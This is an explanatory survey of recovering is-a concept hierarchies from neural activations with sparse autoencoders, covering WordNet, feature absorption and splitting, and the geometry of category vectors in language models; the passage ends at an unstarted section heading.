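# Recovering concept hierarchies from neural activations: sparse dictionaries, hierarchical topic models and taxonomy induction

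## What would it mean to recover an is-a hierarchy from activations?

A concept hierarchy places kinds under broader kinds, such as corgis and poodles under dogs, and dogs under animals. Lexicographers and biologists write these hierarchies by hand, but some researchers hope to extract them automatically from a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a word or a picture. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few reusable pieces, in the hope that each piece matches one human concept. If a language model holds the information that a corgi is a dog, the SAE should have one piece for corgi and another for dog, and both should appear in the sum when a text mentions a corgi, but often only one does.

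Two older fields also build concept trees from text. A hierarchical topic model takes the word counts of each document in a collection and returns a tree of topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over words that tend to occur in the same documents. Taxonomy induction takes a body of text, often with a list of terms to arrange, and returns a graph of is-a links between terms.

### The is-a relation

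The is-a relation holds between a kind and a broader kind that contains it. The broader kind is the parent, the narrower one is the child, and two children of the same parent are siblings. Researchers usually check recovered English hierarchies against WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began to build by hand in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one meaning. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) say that meaning x falls under meaning y if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y".

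The is-a relation is transitive: if a corgi is a dog and a dog is an animal, then a corgi is an animal. It is also asymmetric, since dogs are not a kind of corgi. Properties pass down from a category to its subcategories and members, so someone who knows that Rex is a collie can assume he has hair and four legs.

If every kind had exactly one parent, the hierarchy would be a tree. WordNet comes close. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 82,114 noun synsets in version 3.0 and found 1,421 with more than one parent, nearly all of them with two. "Person", for example, sits under both "organism" and "causal agent". The general shape is therefore a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from parent to child without forming loops and a child can have several parents. Koeva and Hristov doubt that all the extra links are is-a links. On their view, one parent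 is usually the true one, and the others record something else, such as what the thing is used for. Some links are redundant. WordNet puts helium directly under "chemical element" and also under "noble gas", which is already under "chemical element". Deleting such shortcuts is called transitive reduction. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, represent the hierarchies they look for in SAEs as directed acyclic graphs with the shortcuts removed.

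The words "is a" cover more than one relation. "Fido is a dog" places an individual in a kind, while "a corgi is a dog" places one kind within a broader one. Brachman (1983), in *What is-a is and isn't*, catalogued the common meanings of is-a links in the knowledge systems of the time and recommended breaking the link into its components. Here, "is-a" refers only to the relation between kinds.

Part-of also builds hierarchies (finger, hand, body), but it is a different relation from is-a. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, show the difference with a syllogism. Wings are parts of birds and birds are creatures, so wings are parts of creatures, but it doesn't follow that wings are creatures. They also distinguish parts from things that are merely attached, such as an earring on an ear. A leash is related to a dog in roughly the same way. The words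 "leash" and "dog" tend to occur together, but neither names a kind of the other.

A method that uses only information about which concepts occur together can easily confuse these relations. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines a parent feature as one that fires every time its child fires. Every true is-a link should pass this test, but passing is never enough to establish one, because some other relations pass too. If every photograph of a leash in a dataset also showed a dog, the test would classify leashes as a kind of dog. Grandien and colleagues deliberately allow some links that are not is-a, such as "tennis racket" under "tennis", because the racket is a specific aspect of the sport. This is a reasonable choice for organising a large set of concepts, but it makes their target broader than is-a.

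### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for the token, called its activation vector. Image models compute similar vectors for whole pictures or patches of them.

Most work with SAEs assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and that a network expresses a concept by adding some amount of its direction to the vector. Chanin and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis. A network could hold more concepts than its vectors have entries if the directions overlap slightly, an idea known as superposition.

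The running example needs four directions. Let $a$ be the direction for animal, $d$ whatever dogs add to animals, $c$ whatever corgis add to dogs, and $p$ whatever poodles add to dogs. The activation vector on the token "corgi" is then

$$x = a + d + c,$$

plus a great deal else (grammar, the language of the text, the position in the sentence) that the example ignores. On "poodle" it is $a + d + p$, on "dog" it is $a + d$, and on "heron" it contains $a$ and neither $d$ nor $c$. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, work with the same additive picture, in which "corgi" is "dog" plus a corgi-specific remainder. They draw the consequence that a vector encoding corgi must also encode dog. Whether real networks are this tidy is a separate empirical question.

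An SAE tries to find $a$, $d$, $c$ and $p$ from a large pile of activation vectors, without labels. Its first half, the encoder, computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $f$ has one entry for each latent, that is, for each unit of the SAE. A latent fires when its entry is above zero. There are usually many more latents than entries in $x$. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input:

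$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is an atom, the direction that one latent adds, and that latent's entry in $f$ sets how much of it to add. The atoms together make up the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the word "latent" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts that the network is supposed to hold.

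Training adjusts both halves to make a two-part loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the summed strength of all the latents, weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of latents that fire, low. But L0 changes in whole-number jumps, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly and uses L1 instead. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used an L1 term of this kind on a small language model, Pythia-70M. The main alternative is TopK, which keeps only the K strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, making the penalty unnecessary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*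 (2026) still presents the same combination of reconstruction loss and sparsity penalty.

This loss has no term for parents, children or kinds. The latents form an unordered set, and training rewards accurate reconstruction from few of them. Any hierarchy in the result has to come from the data and persist despite the pressure to use few latents.

### One corgi token, five outcomes

A faithful dictionary would have one latent each for animal, dog, corgi and poodle, with atoms $a$, $d$, $c$ and $p$. On the token "corgi", the first three latents would fire and the poodle latent would not. The dog latent would fire on corgis, poodles and dogs of no stated breed, and on nothing else, so we could tell whether the network was representing a dog from that latent's activation alone.

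The table compares this dictionary with four worse ones. Brackets mark what a single atom contributes. The coefficients are illustrative, except for 0.25, which comes from a toy experiment.

| Outcome | Latents that fire on "corgi" | Sum that the decoder produces |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | animal, dog, corgi | $a + d + c$ |
| Hard absorption | animal, corgi | $a + (d + c)$ |
| Soft absorption | animal, dog at strength 0.3, corgi | $a + 0.3d + (0.7d + c)$ |
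| Mixing | animal, one blurred dog latent | $a + (d + 0.25c)$ |
| Feature splitting | animal, corgi (no dog latent exists) | $a + (d + c)$ |

In **hard absorption**, the dog latent works on most dogs but stays silent on the corgi. The corgi atom now includes the dog direction, so the reconstruction is still perfect and the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. Anyone who uses the dog latent to detect dogs will miss the corgi. Chanin and colleagues named the effect after a case in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, where a latent fires on tokens that start with S with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81. It fails on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fires instead. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in artificial data with a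 known tree, where a parent latent in a standard SAE went quiet when its children fired. Sparsity pressure causes this because it favors activating one latent over two.

In **soft absorption**, both latents fire, but the parent fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly. In the table, the corgi atom contains 0.7 of the dog direction, so when the corgi latent fires at full strength, the dog latent only has to supply the remaining 0.3. On a less typical corgi, where the corgi latent fires at 0.5, the dog latent has to supply 0.65. The dog latent is therefore weaker on the more typical corgi, even though that corgi is no less definitely a dog. Grandien and colleagues introduced the term, and in SAEs for image models they found that parent and child strengths matched poorly even after they had screened out most hard absorption. *A is for Absorption* leaves these cases out of its absorption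 rate, because it only counts tokens on which none of the parent's main latents fire. The paper describes the rate as a likely underestimate, partly for that reason.

In **mixing**, one atom contains both the dog and the corgi directions, and its latent fires on dogs generally, so you can't tell from its firing which concept is present. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) produced this deliberately with an SAE too small for its data. They gave it a single latent for two artificial concepts, a parent present on a quarter of inputs and a child present on a fifth of those. The latent pointed mostly at the parent, with a component of the child about a quarter as large. If the parent were dog and the child corgi, the SAE's reconstruction would leave out most of what is specific to a corgi and add a small corgi component to every poodle. Every reconstruction would be wrong,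 but the average error would be lower than with an atom containing only the dog direction.

Hard absorption can be confused with mixing because its corgi atom also contains both directions. They differ in the encoder. An absorbing corgi latent fires only on corgis, so its firing identifies the breed, whereas a mixed latent fires on any dog. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses "feature absorption" for the collapse of a parent and its children (fruit with apple, banana and pear) into one shared direction, which is closer to mixing. Absorption figures from different papers may therefore measure different things.

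**Feature splitting** becomes visible when two dictionaries for the same network are compared. The smaller one has a single dog latent, while the larger one has latents for corgis, poodles and other breeds but no general dog latent. The standard example is a "math" latent that is replaced by "algebra" and "geometry" latents. On a corgi token, the result is identical to hard absorption, term by term, so that token can't distinguish the two. The difference is whether a general dog latent fires on poodles or on dogs of no stated breed. The boundary is soft, because if every breed latent absorbed the dog direction, the dog latent would fire only on dogs of no stated breed. *A is for Absorption* treats absorption as a troublesome variety of splitting.

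Splitting can be harmless. For example, the same paper found separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase and uppercase L, and checking both is enough to detect "starts with L". Splitting is a more serious problem for an is-a hierarchy, because the parent has no latent of its own, and recovering it requires knowing in advance which breeds to pool.

### Which hierarchy?

Someone who claims that an SAE has recovered "the hierarchy" could mean the hierarchy of kinds in the world (usually as WordNet records it), the relations the network represents, or the arrangement researchers produce by linking the SAE's latents. These three can all differ from one another.

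WordNet records how English speakers talk. Miller and colleagues point out that botanists have little use for the everyday word "tree", which groups many gymnosperms with many angiosperms. WordNet also has far more levels than most people use when they think. Between "dog" and "animal" it places canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate. A network can lack a direction for "placental" without being wrong about dogs, and a sparse dictionary that places "dog" directly under "animal" may describe that network accurately.

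Grandien and colleagues report a case of the opposite kind. They trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. One of the resulting hierarchies had a concept "pool" at the top, with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. By WordNet's standard, this is an error. They attribute it to CLIP's training on language, which they say pulled together pictures that look nothing alike but share a word. If that's right, the SAE represented CLIP accurately, and the mismatch with the world is in CLIP itself. The same SAE grouped angels with birds, probably because of the wings, and placed eggs under chickens alongside hens and roosters, though an egg is not a kind of chicken. The explanations are plausible, but the hierarchy alone can't confirm them. Confirming them would require examining CLIP's own vectors, without the SAE, to see whether billiard tables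 are close to swimming pools.

Hard absorption produces the reverse situation. The network may represent every corgi as a dog, with the direction $d$ present each time, while the dictionary's dog latent doesn't activate on corgis. A score against WordNet evaluates only the dictionary, so when corgi is missing under dog, the score can't show whether the network never had the link or the dictionary lost it.

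## Do neural networks hold is-a relations in a form a dictionary could find?

To test whether a network itself encodes the link from corgi to dog, researchers have to examine its own vectors using a list of known categories, without an SAE. They have done this mostly on language models, and have found that words from one category share a direction, which narrower categories inherit. They also describe a neat geometry built on these directions, but it is much less clear how far that geometry reflects meaning.

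### A vector for "dog"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what the vectors should look like if every concept has a clean direction of its own. They studied the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token. By then the model has boiled the text so far down to one vector, $\ell$. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary also has a fixed vector $g(y)$, its unembedding, and the token's probability grows with the dot product of the two:

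$$P(y \mid \ell) \propto e^{\ell \cdot g(y)}.$$

Adding a vector $v$ to $\ell$ therefore changes the log odds between two tokens by $v \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$, whatever the text was.

Park and colleagues define the direction for "dog" by the effect of adding it to $\ell$. This should make dog words more likely without changing the odds between one dog word and another. If "corgi" became more likely relative to "poodle", the direction would be a blend of dog and corgi. By the formula above, every dog word must therefore have the same dot product with the dog direction. All the other words also share a common value, which a shift of the origin sets to zero.

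A direction has no natural length, so you can't yet subtract one concept from another. The shared dot product supplies the length. Park and colleagues scale the dog vector $\ell_{\text{dog}}$ so that

$$\ell_{\text{dog}} \cdot g(y) = \|\ell_{\text{dog}}\|^2 \ \text{ for dog words}, \qquad 0 \ \text{ for all others}.$$

They then prove that a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a remainder at a right angle to it. For example, let dog be $(2, 0, 0)$, corgi $(2, 1, 0)$ and poodle $(2, 0, 1)$. The remainders, $(0, 1, 0)$ for corgi and $(0, 0, 1)$ for poodle, both have a dot product of zero with dog. If corgi were $(2.5, 1, 0)$ instead, its remainder would be $(0.5, 1, 0)$, whose dot product with dog is 1. A push towards dogs would then also favour corgis over other dogs, which the definition rules out.

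In the running example, the dog vector is $a + d$ and the two sideways steps are $c$ and $p$. Applying the theorem at every level of the chain shows that $a$, $d$ and $c$ are perpendicular to one another. The sibling steps $c$ and $p$ also happen to be perpendicular here, but the theorem doesn't require it.

The vectors for sibling concepts form a simplex, which is a line segment for two siblings, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. This result also assumes that the model can give the siblings any mix of probabilities. If the vectors for corgi, poodle and beagle lay on a single line, no step along it could make "beagle" more likely without also changing the odds between the other two. The three vectors must therefore form a triangle, which is perpendicular to the dog vector.

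Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues whiten the space by subtracting the average token vector and rescaling until the tokens vary equally in every direction. When they skipped the rescaling, the right angles between parents and remainders disappeared. This is a difficulty for SAEs, whose reconstruction error uses ordinary distance. The whitening method also works only at the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the internal layers, where many SAEs are trained, as an open question.

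### What the WordNet tests found

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 entries. They gathered all the words beneath each WordNet synset and kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. The corgi synset was far too narrow to qualify. The narrowest animal groups that qualified were at the level of carnivores and even-toed ungulates, so the corgi example extrapolates from coarser categories.

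They fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words, then projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where 1 means full membership. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out scores fell to about 0. The held-out scores are the paper's strongest result, because those words had no part in the fitting. The vectors for sibling categories such as bird and mammal pointed partly the same way, as they should if both contain the animal vector, and this resemblance vanished under shuffling. As predicted, parent and remainder were nearly at right angles, with cosines close to zero. Results on a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, were similar.

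The paper also reports a steering test, in which adding the vector that leads from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1, a factor of about 170. The log odds between mammal and reptile words changed by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds between a particular mammal word and a particular reptile word often rose or fell by a factor of about three. These changes can be calculated from the token vectors alone, without running the model on any text. The test therefore checks whether the vectors fit together as the definition requires, but not whether the network uses them when it processes text about animals.

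### Are right angles cheap?

In a space of 2,048 dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or about 0.02. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this fact and whitening together explain the right angles and the simplices. They ran Park's code on categories made of random, unrelated objects and found the same geometry, then found it again with an untrained token matrix. Words for joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

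They support this with a made-up hierarchy of six tokens in six dimensions, assuming that whitening has made the token vectors exactly perpendicular. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant", a special kind of blegg. The hierarchy is meaningless, but the theorem still holds for it. The post defines the blegg vector as the sum of its three members, which breaks the parent-child right angle because the dot product is −2. Using the average, as Park's scaling requires, makes the dot product exactly zero. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so Golechha and colleagues expect the theorem to hold approximately for them.

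In a reply on the forum, Park agreed that the first version of the paper had lacked baselines. The revised version compares each category with a randomly chosen "parent", and those cosines are far from zero. This is expected, because if two unrelated vectors $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $u - v$ and $v$ is about −0.71. The parent-child test would therefore fail badly if all the vectors were perpendicular to one another, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result.

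Nested word lists do explain the right angles, though. Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors but kept the lists, so a "child" might hold dog, sandwich and running while its "parent" held those plus France and diamond. The right angles remained, as in the blegg example, so the original test could not distinguish a real hierarchy from a nonsensical one.

The revised paper therefore adds a harder test, in which each category's vector comes from its own random 70% of the words, so the child's list is no longer fully contained in the parent's. The cosine moved to around −0.2 for shuffled vectors but stayed near zero for the real ones. This makes sense because a vector built from unrelated words mostly records which words went into it, so leaving some out spoils the match. Real animal words have something in common, which the remaining words still contribute when others are left out.

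On the emotions, Park pointed out that the critics made their plot without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park got a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference of the two. The pair therefore fails the parent-child test, as it should. The slight positive similarity between opposites still looks odd. In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, the critics relayed an explanation from Park's group that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two needn't oppose each other. The critics remained worried about what this means for steering.

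The critics are right that the simplices carry almost no information, because a handful of points in 2,048 dimensions will form a simplex unless something forces them onto a common line or plane. A commenter who repeated the exercise with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, though their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. The right angles held up under the harder test, but the held-out words and the resemblance between siblings are better evidence that the model's vectors reflect categories.

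### Is-a, or shared contexts?

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but offer a simpler explanation, which is that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. They measured how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts, and found that this excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of is-a steps between the words. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve is $f(k) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235k}$, where $k$ is the number of steps.

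A curve like this is enough to produce a hierarchy. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, in effect takes a table of these co-occurrence scores and keeps its strongest patterns (its leading eigenvectors). For example, a small hierarchy might have bird and fish under animal, and flower and tree under plant. Siblings are then two steps apart and cousins are four. One pattern contrasts the animals with the plants, and its strength is $f(0) + f(2) - 2f(4)$, or about 2.11. Another contrasts bird with fish, and its strength is $f(0) - f(2)$, or about 1.80. The broad contrast is stronger whenever siblings co-occur more than cousins do. Nava and Wyart prove that for full binary trees, the splits come out in order from coarse to fine.

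They checked this on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The leading patterns in word2vec vectors matched the predicted ones far better than chance, and so did those in Gemma 2B's token vectors, with or without whitening. They then ran Park's parent-child test on artificial vectors built only from tree distances and the fitted curve, using the same 70% sampling under which the shuffled baseline had failed. The cosines were again close to, but not exactly, zero.

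So the control that answered Golechha and colleagues can't distinguish a model that represents "is a kind of" from one that represents only which words occur together. The result is somewhat circular, since the distances used to build the artificial vectors already encoded the tree. Still, it shows that an average fall-off in co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry. Park's explanation, that the geometry exists because it lets the model adjust one concept without disturbing another, may be true, but the right angles are not evidence for it.

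Co-occurrence is also symmetric ("dog" appears near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" appears near "dog"), whereas the is-a relation runs one way. Park's vectors distinguish parent from child because the child's is longer (in the example, corgi has length $\sqrt{5}$ and dog 2). But the vectors come from WordNet's own word lists, where the parent's list is longer, and averaging over more unrelated words gives a shorter vector anyway. In Nava and Wyart's theory, the strongest pattern varies only with depth in the tree, so co-occurrence statistics alone could leave some trace of which concepts are more general.

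Neither group tested the word pairs that would best distinguish is-a relations from co-occurrence. "Leash" and "dog" share many contexts without an is-a link, while some true is-a pairs, like "corgi" and "vertebrate", presumably almost never appear in the same sentence. Vectors that place "leash" under "dog" as readily as "corgi" would be encoding co-occurrence, whereas a link from "corgi" to "vertebrate" stronger than the word counts suggest would mean they encode something more. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 models and concluded that what their concept geometries have in common does not reduce to co-occurrence statistics. This is only a hint, because they didn't test is-a links.

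### Recovering a parent, and moving it

Token vectors are the same in every sentence, so they can't show what a network computes as it processes text. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) looks at the middle layers instead, using a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding. The method also handles names that span several tokens, which Park's method cannot.

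They give the model a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of" and compute how a small change in the vector for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer alters the vector for "Japan" at a later one. Averaging over many examples gives a linear map from children to parents. Running the map backwards turns each parent into a direction among the children's vectors, such as a "part of Japan" direction. By default, they use a separate map for each subject area and each level of the tree.

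They score these directions on accuracy and causality. Accuracy is the share of children whose vector has its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. Causality, a steering score, is how often the model assigns the new parent a higher probability than the old one after they subtract the old parent's direction and add the new parent's. They test only on facts the model already gets right, in branches of the tree held out of training.

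On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged 0.75 and causality 0.56, compared with 0.55 and 0.35 for a standard linear classifier. With the parent labels shuffled, accuracy fell below 0.02 on all four models. Steering Llama 3.1 8B in random directions almost never worked (0.0014).

Only some of the five subject areas concern the is-a relation between kinds. Locations are related as parts to wholes. "Babe Ruth is a baseball player" places an individual in a kind, and the organization examples are similar. Organisms, which the table lists beside locations, are the closest match to the relation between corgis and dogs.

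| Model | Organisms, accuracy | Organisms, causality | Locations, accuracy | Locations, causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

In Qwen3 14B, an organism's correct parent is easy to read from the activations, but changing the activations along the direction that reveals it has little effect on the model's predictions. An SAE could therefore find and correctly label a direction that the model barely uses. The method also works about as well on part-of relations as on is-a relations, or better, so it picks up hierarchy in general, not just is-a relations.

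There is no sign of a single, general "is a kind of" operation. On Llama 3.1 8B, one map shared across all areas and levels kept most of the accuracy (0.66) but lost much of the causality (0.36). When Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one area and used it to steer in another, the steering mostly failed, although the areas' point clouds had similar overall shapes.

The levels of a real hierarchy should also be consistent with each other. If an edit changes Tokyo's parent from Japan to France, the model should also place Tokyo in Western Europe and Europe. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked the model about each level separately. Sometimes all the levels changed together, as when an edit from Israel to Morocco led the model to place the city of Tiberias in Morocco, Northern Africa and Africa. When the higher levels should have stayed the same, as with a move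 from Japan to China, they remained correct 85% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B.

When an edit should have changed all three levels, the country switched in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If the change travelled up the tree from the country, the continent should not switch more often than the country. In at least roughly a third of cases, the continent must have switched without the country. Perhaps the edit pushes predictions towards Europe in general, which is enough to change the continent but often not the country. Sakata and colleagues say their results don't establish that changes spread step by step through the ancestors, or that an edit rewrites the whole tree for any one item. Unedited predictions can also be incoherent. The directions for Llama 3.1 8B correctly place the dolphin under cetaceans, but then place it among the fish.

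### Hierarchies without words

Vision models offer a way around the problem of word co-occurrence. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image model trained without category labels. They trained SAEs on its activations at every layer and compared the latents with the category tree of ImageNet, a large photo collection whose categories come from WordNet. The latents reflected the tree, mainly in the later layers. Information about the categories increased from layer to layer in the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image.

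Visual similarity could explain this result, though word counts can't. Corgis look more like poodles than like herons, so a model that groups similar pictures will reproduce much of any animal taxonomy without representing kinds. The study does examine the SAE itself, and shows that a sparse dictionary can pick up taxonomic structure. But latents can align with the ImageNet tree even if no single latent fires on every dog.

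### Which vectors should the dictionary hold?

Researchers hope to find one SAE latent for animal, another for mammal and another for bird, but Park and colleagues note that the full vectors for these concepts overlap heavily because they share the animal part. In the three-dimensional example, the cosine is 0.89 between dog and corgi and 0.80 between corgi and poodle, which makes these directions hard to separate. Park and colleagues suggest storing the differences instead, starting with animal, then what mammals add to animals and what birds add. These are the $a$, $d$, $c$ and $p$ of the running example, and some later dictionary architectures start from them.

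A dictionary atom is a single fixed direction, but a concept's representation changes with the prompt. Hu and colleagues tracked the representations of about a thousand words as the prompt changed from a neutral one to one about, say, the word's category or its sensory properties. Each word shifted in its own way, and the most common direction of movement accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. More concrete words spread in fewer directions, which should make words like "corgi" easier for a dictionary to capture.

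A dictionary that stores full vectors and one that stores differences can both rebuild the corgi vector perfectly. The first uses a single atom, $(2, 1, 0)$. The second adds the corgi remainder $(0, 1, 0)$ to the dog atom $(2, 0, 0)$, so two latents have to fire instead of one.

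## Why does a sparse dictionary lose the parent concept?

The sparsity term in an SAE's loss grows with every latent that fires. Reconstructing a corgi's activation vector from two latents, one for dog and one for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, therefore adds a larger sparsity penalty than reconstructing the same vector from one. This small difference is enough to stop the dog latent from firing on corgis. A smaller dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because an SAE with too few latents mixes parent and child features together.

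### The cost of a corgi

Let $d$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, where $d$ represents dog and $c$ represents what is special to corgis. Suppose a quarter of dog tokens refer to corgis and have the vector $d + c$, while the rest have the vector $d$.

A dictionary with separate atoms for $d$ and $c$ activates one latent on a plain dog and two on a corgi, each at strength 1. L0 and L1 therefore both average $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.25$.

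The alternative is to give corgis a single merged atom that points along $d + c$ and to keep the dog latent off for them. Exactly one latent then fires on each dog token, so L0 is 1.00. L1 is slightly higher because $d + c$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so an atom of length 1 has to fire at about 1.41 to rebuild it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, describes a standard SAE that keeps its atoms at a fixed length. Without that rule, training could cut L1 to almost nothing by using long atoms and tiny strengths.

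| Code | Strengths on a plain dog | Strengths on a corgi | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate atoms | dog 1 | dog 1, corgi 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Merged corgi atom | dog 1 | corgi 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Both codes reconstruct every vector perfectly, so keeping the concepts separate doesn't reduce the reconstruction error, and any sparsity penalty, however small, makes the total loss lower for the merged code.

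Merging reduces the number of active latents more when more breeds have their own latents. If named breeds made up 80% of dog tokens and each had a latent, the separate code would average 1.8 active latents per dog token and the merged code would average one. A wide dictionary has room for more breeds, so merging reduces its number of active latents more.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active, and merging a parent into its child's latent frees one for another feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues tested this with twelve artificial features. The parent appears on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of inputs. An input therefore has 2.14 features on average, but the SAE could use only two latents per input. The SAE learned to represent both parent and child with the child's latent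 when they appear together, which reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90.

### Absorption by degrees

The SAE doesn't have to jump from one code to the other. Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily along a path between them. They describe the path with a number $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). In the dog example, the weights are:

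| Latent | Encoder direction | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | $d - \delta c$ | $d$ |
| Corgi | $c$ | $c + \delta d$ |

A latent's strength is the dot product of its encoder direction with the input, or zero if that is negative. On a plain dog, the dog latent has strength 1 and the corgi latent 0, so the output is $d$. On a corgi, the dog latent has strength $(d - \delta c)\cdot(d + c) = 1 - \delta$ and the corgi latent has strength 1. The output is

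$$(1-\delta)\,d + (c + \delta d) = d + c,$$

which is exact for every value of $\delta$. If $p_{\text{plain}}$ and $p_{\text{corgi}}$ are the shares of plain dogs and corgis, the average L1 is

$$p_{\text{plain}} + p_{\text{corgi}}\,(2 - \delta).$$

Its slope is $-p_{\text{corgi}}$, so every increase in $\delta$ lowers the loss as long as corgis occur. If a quarter of dog tokens are corgis, L1 falls from 1.25 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.00 at $\delta = 1$. Setting $\delta = 0.7$ gives the soft absorption of the running example, in which the dog latent drops to 0.3, and $\delta = 1$ gives hard absorption. L0 alone wouldn't provide this slope, because two latents fire on a corgi at every value of $\delta$ below 1 and the count drops only at $\delta = 1$.

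In the proof, the corgi atom grows longer as it absorbs the parent concept, so the final value is 1.00 rather than 1.10. If atoms are instead fixed at length 1, the strengths on a corgi add up to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This sum keeps falling, from 2 to 1.41, as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion still holds, but the saving is smaller.

The proof covers only this one family of weights, with perpendicular directions and fixed strengths, and it doesn't show that training reaches them. To test this, Chanin and colleagues ran toy experiments with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature (the child), still present on 5% of inputs, appear only alongside another (the parent), which was present on 25%. The parent's latent now shut off whenever the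 child was present, and the child's atom contained both directions. The SAE recovered the two unrelated features as cleanly as before. Since the child was equally common in both runs, the nesting must have caused the change.

Concepts in real networks vary in strength, but a merged atom contains parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't match this variation. In a version where the parent's strength varied, the parent latent supplied the parent strength that the merged atom left out. With parent and child both at 1.0, the parent latent fired at 0.22. It fired at 0.12 when the parent dropped to 0.9, and didn't fire when the parent dropped to 0.75. The same two latents can therefore show soft absorption on one corgi and hard absorption on another.

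Absorption can also happen when the child concept sometimes appears without its parent. When the child appeared alone 5% of the time, the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. The forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* adds that absorption in such cases depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. A "leash" latent could therefore absorb part of the dog direction if leashes nearly always came with dogs.

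### The first-letter experiment

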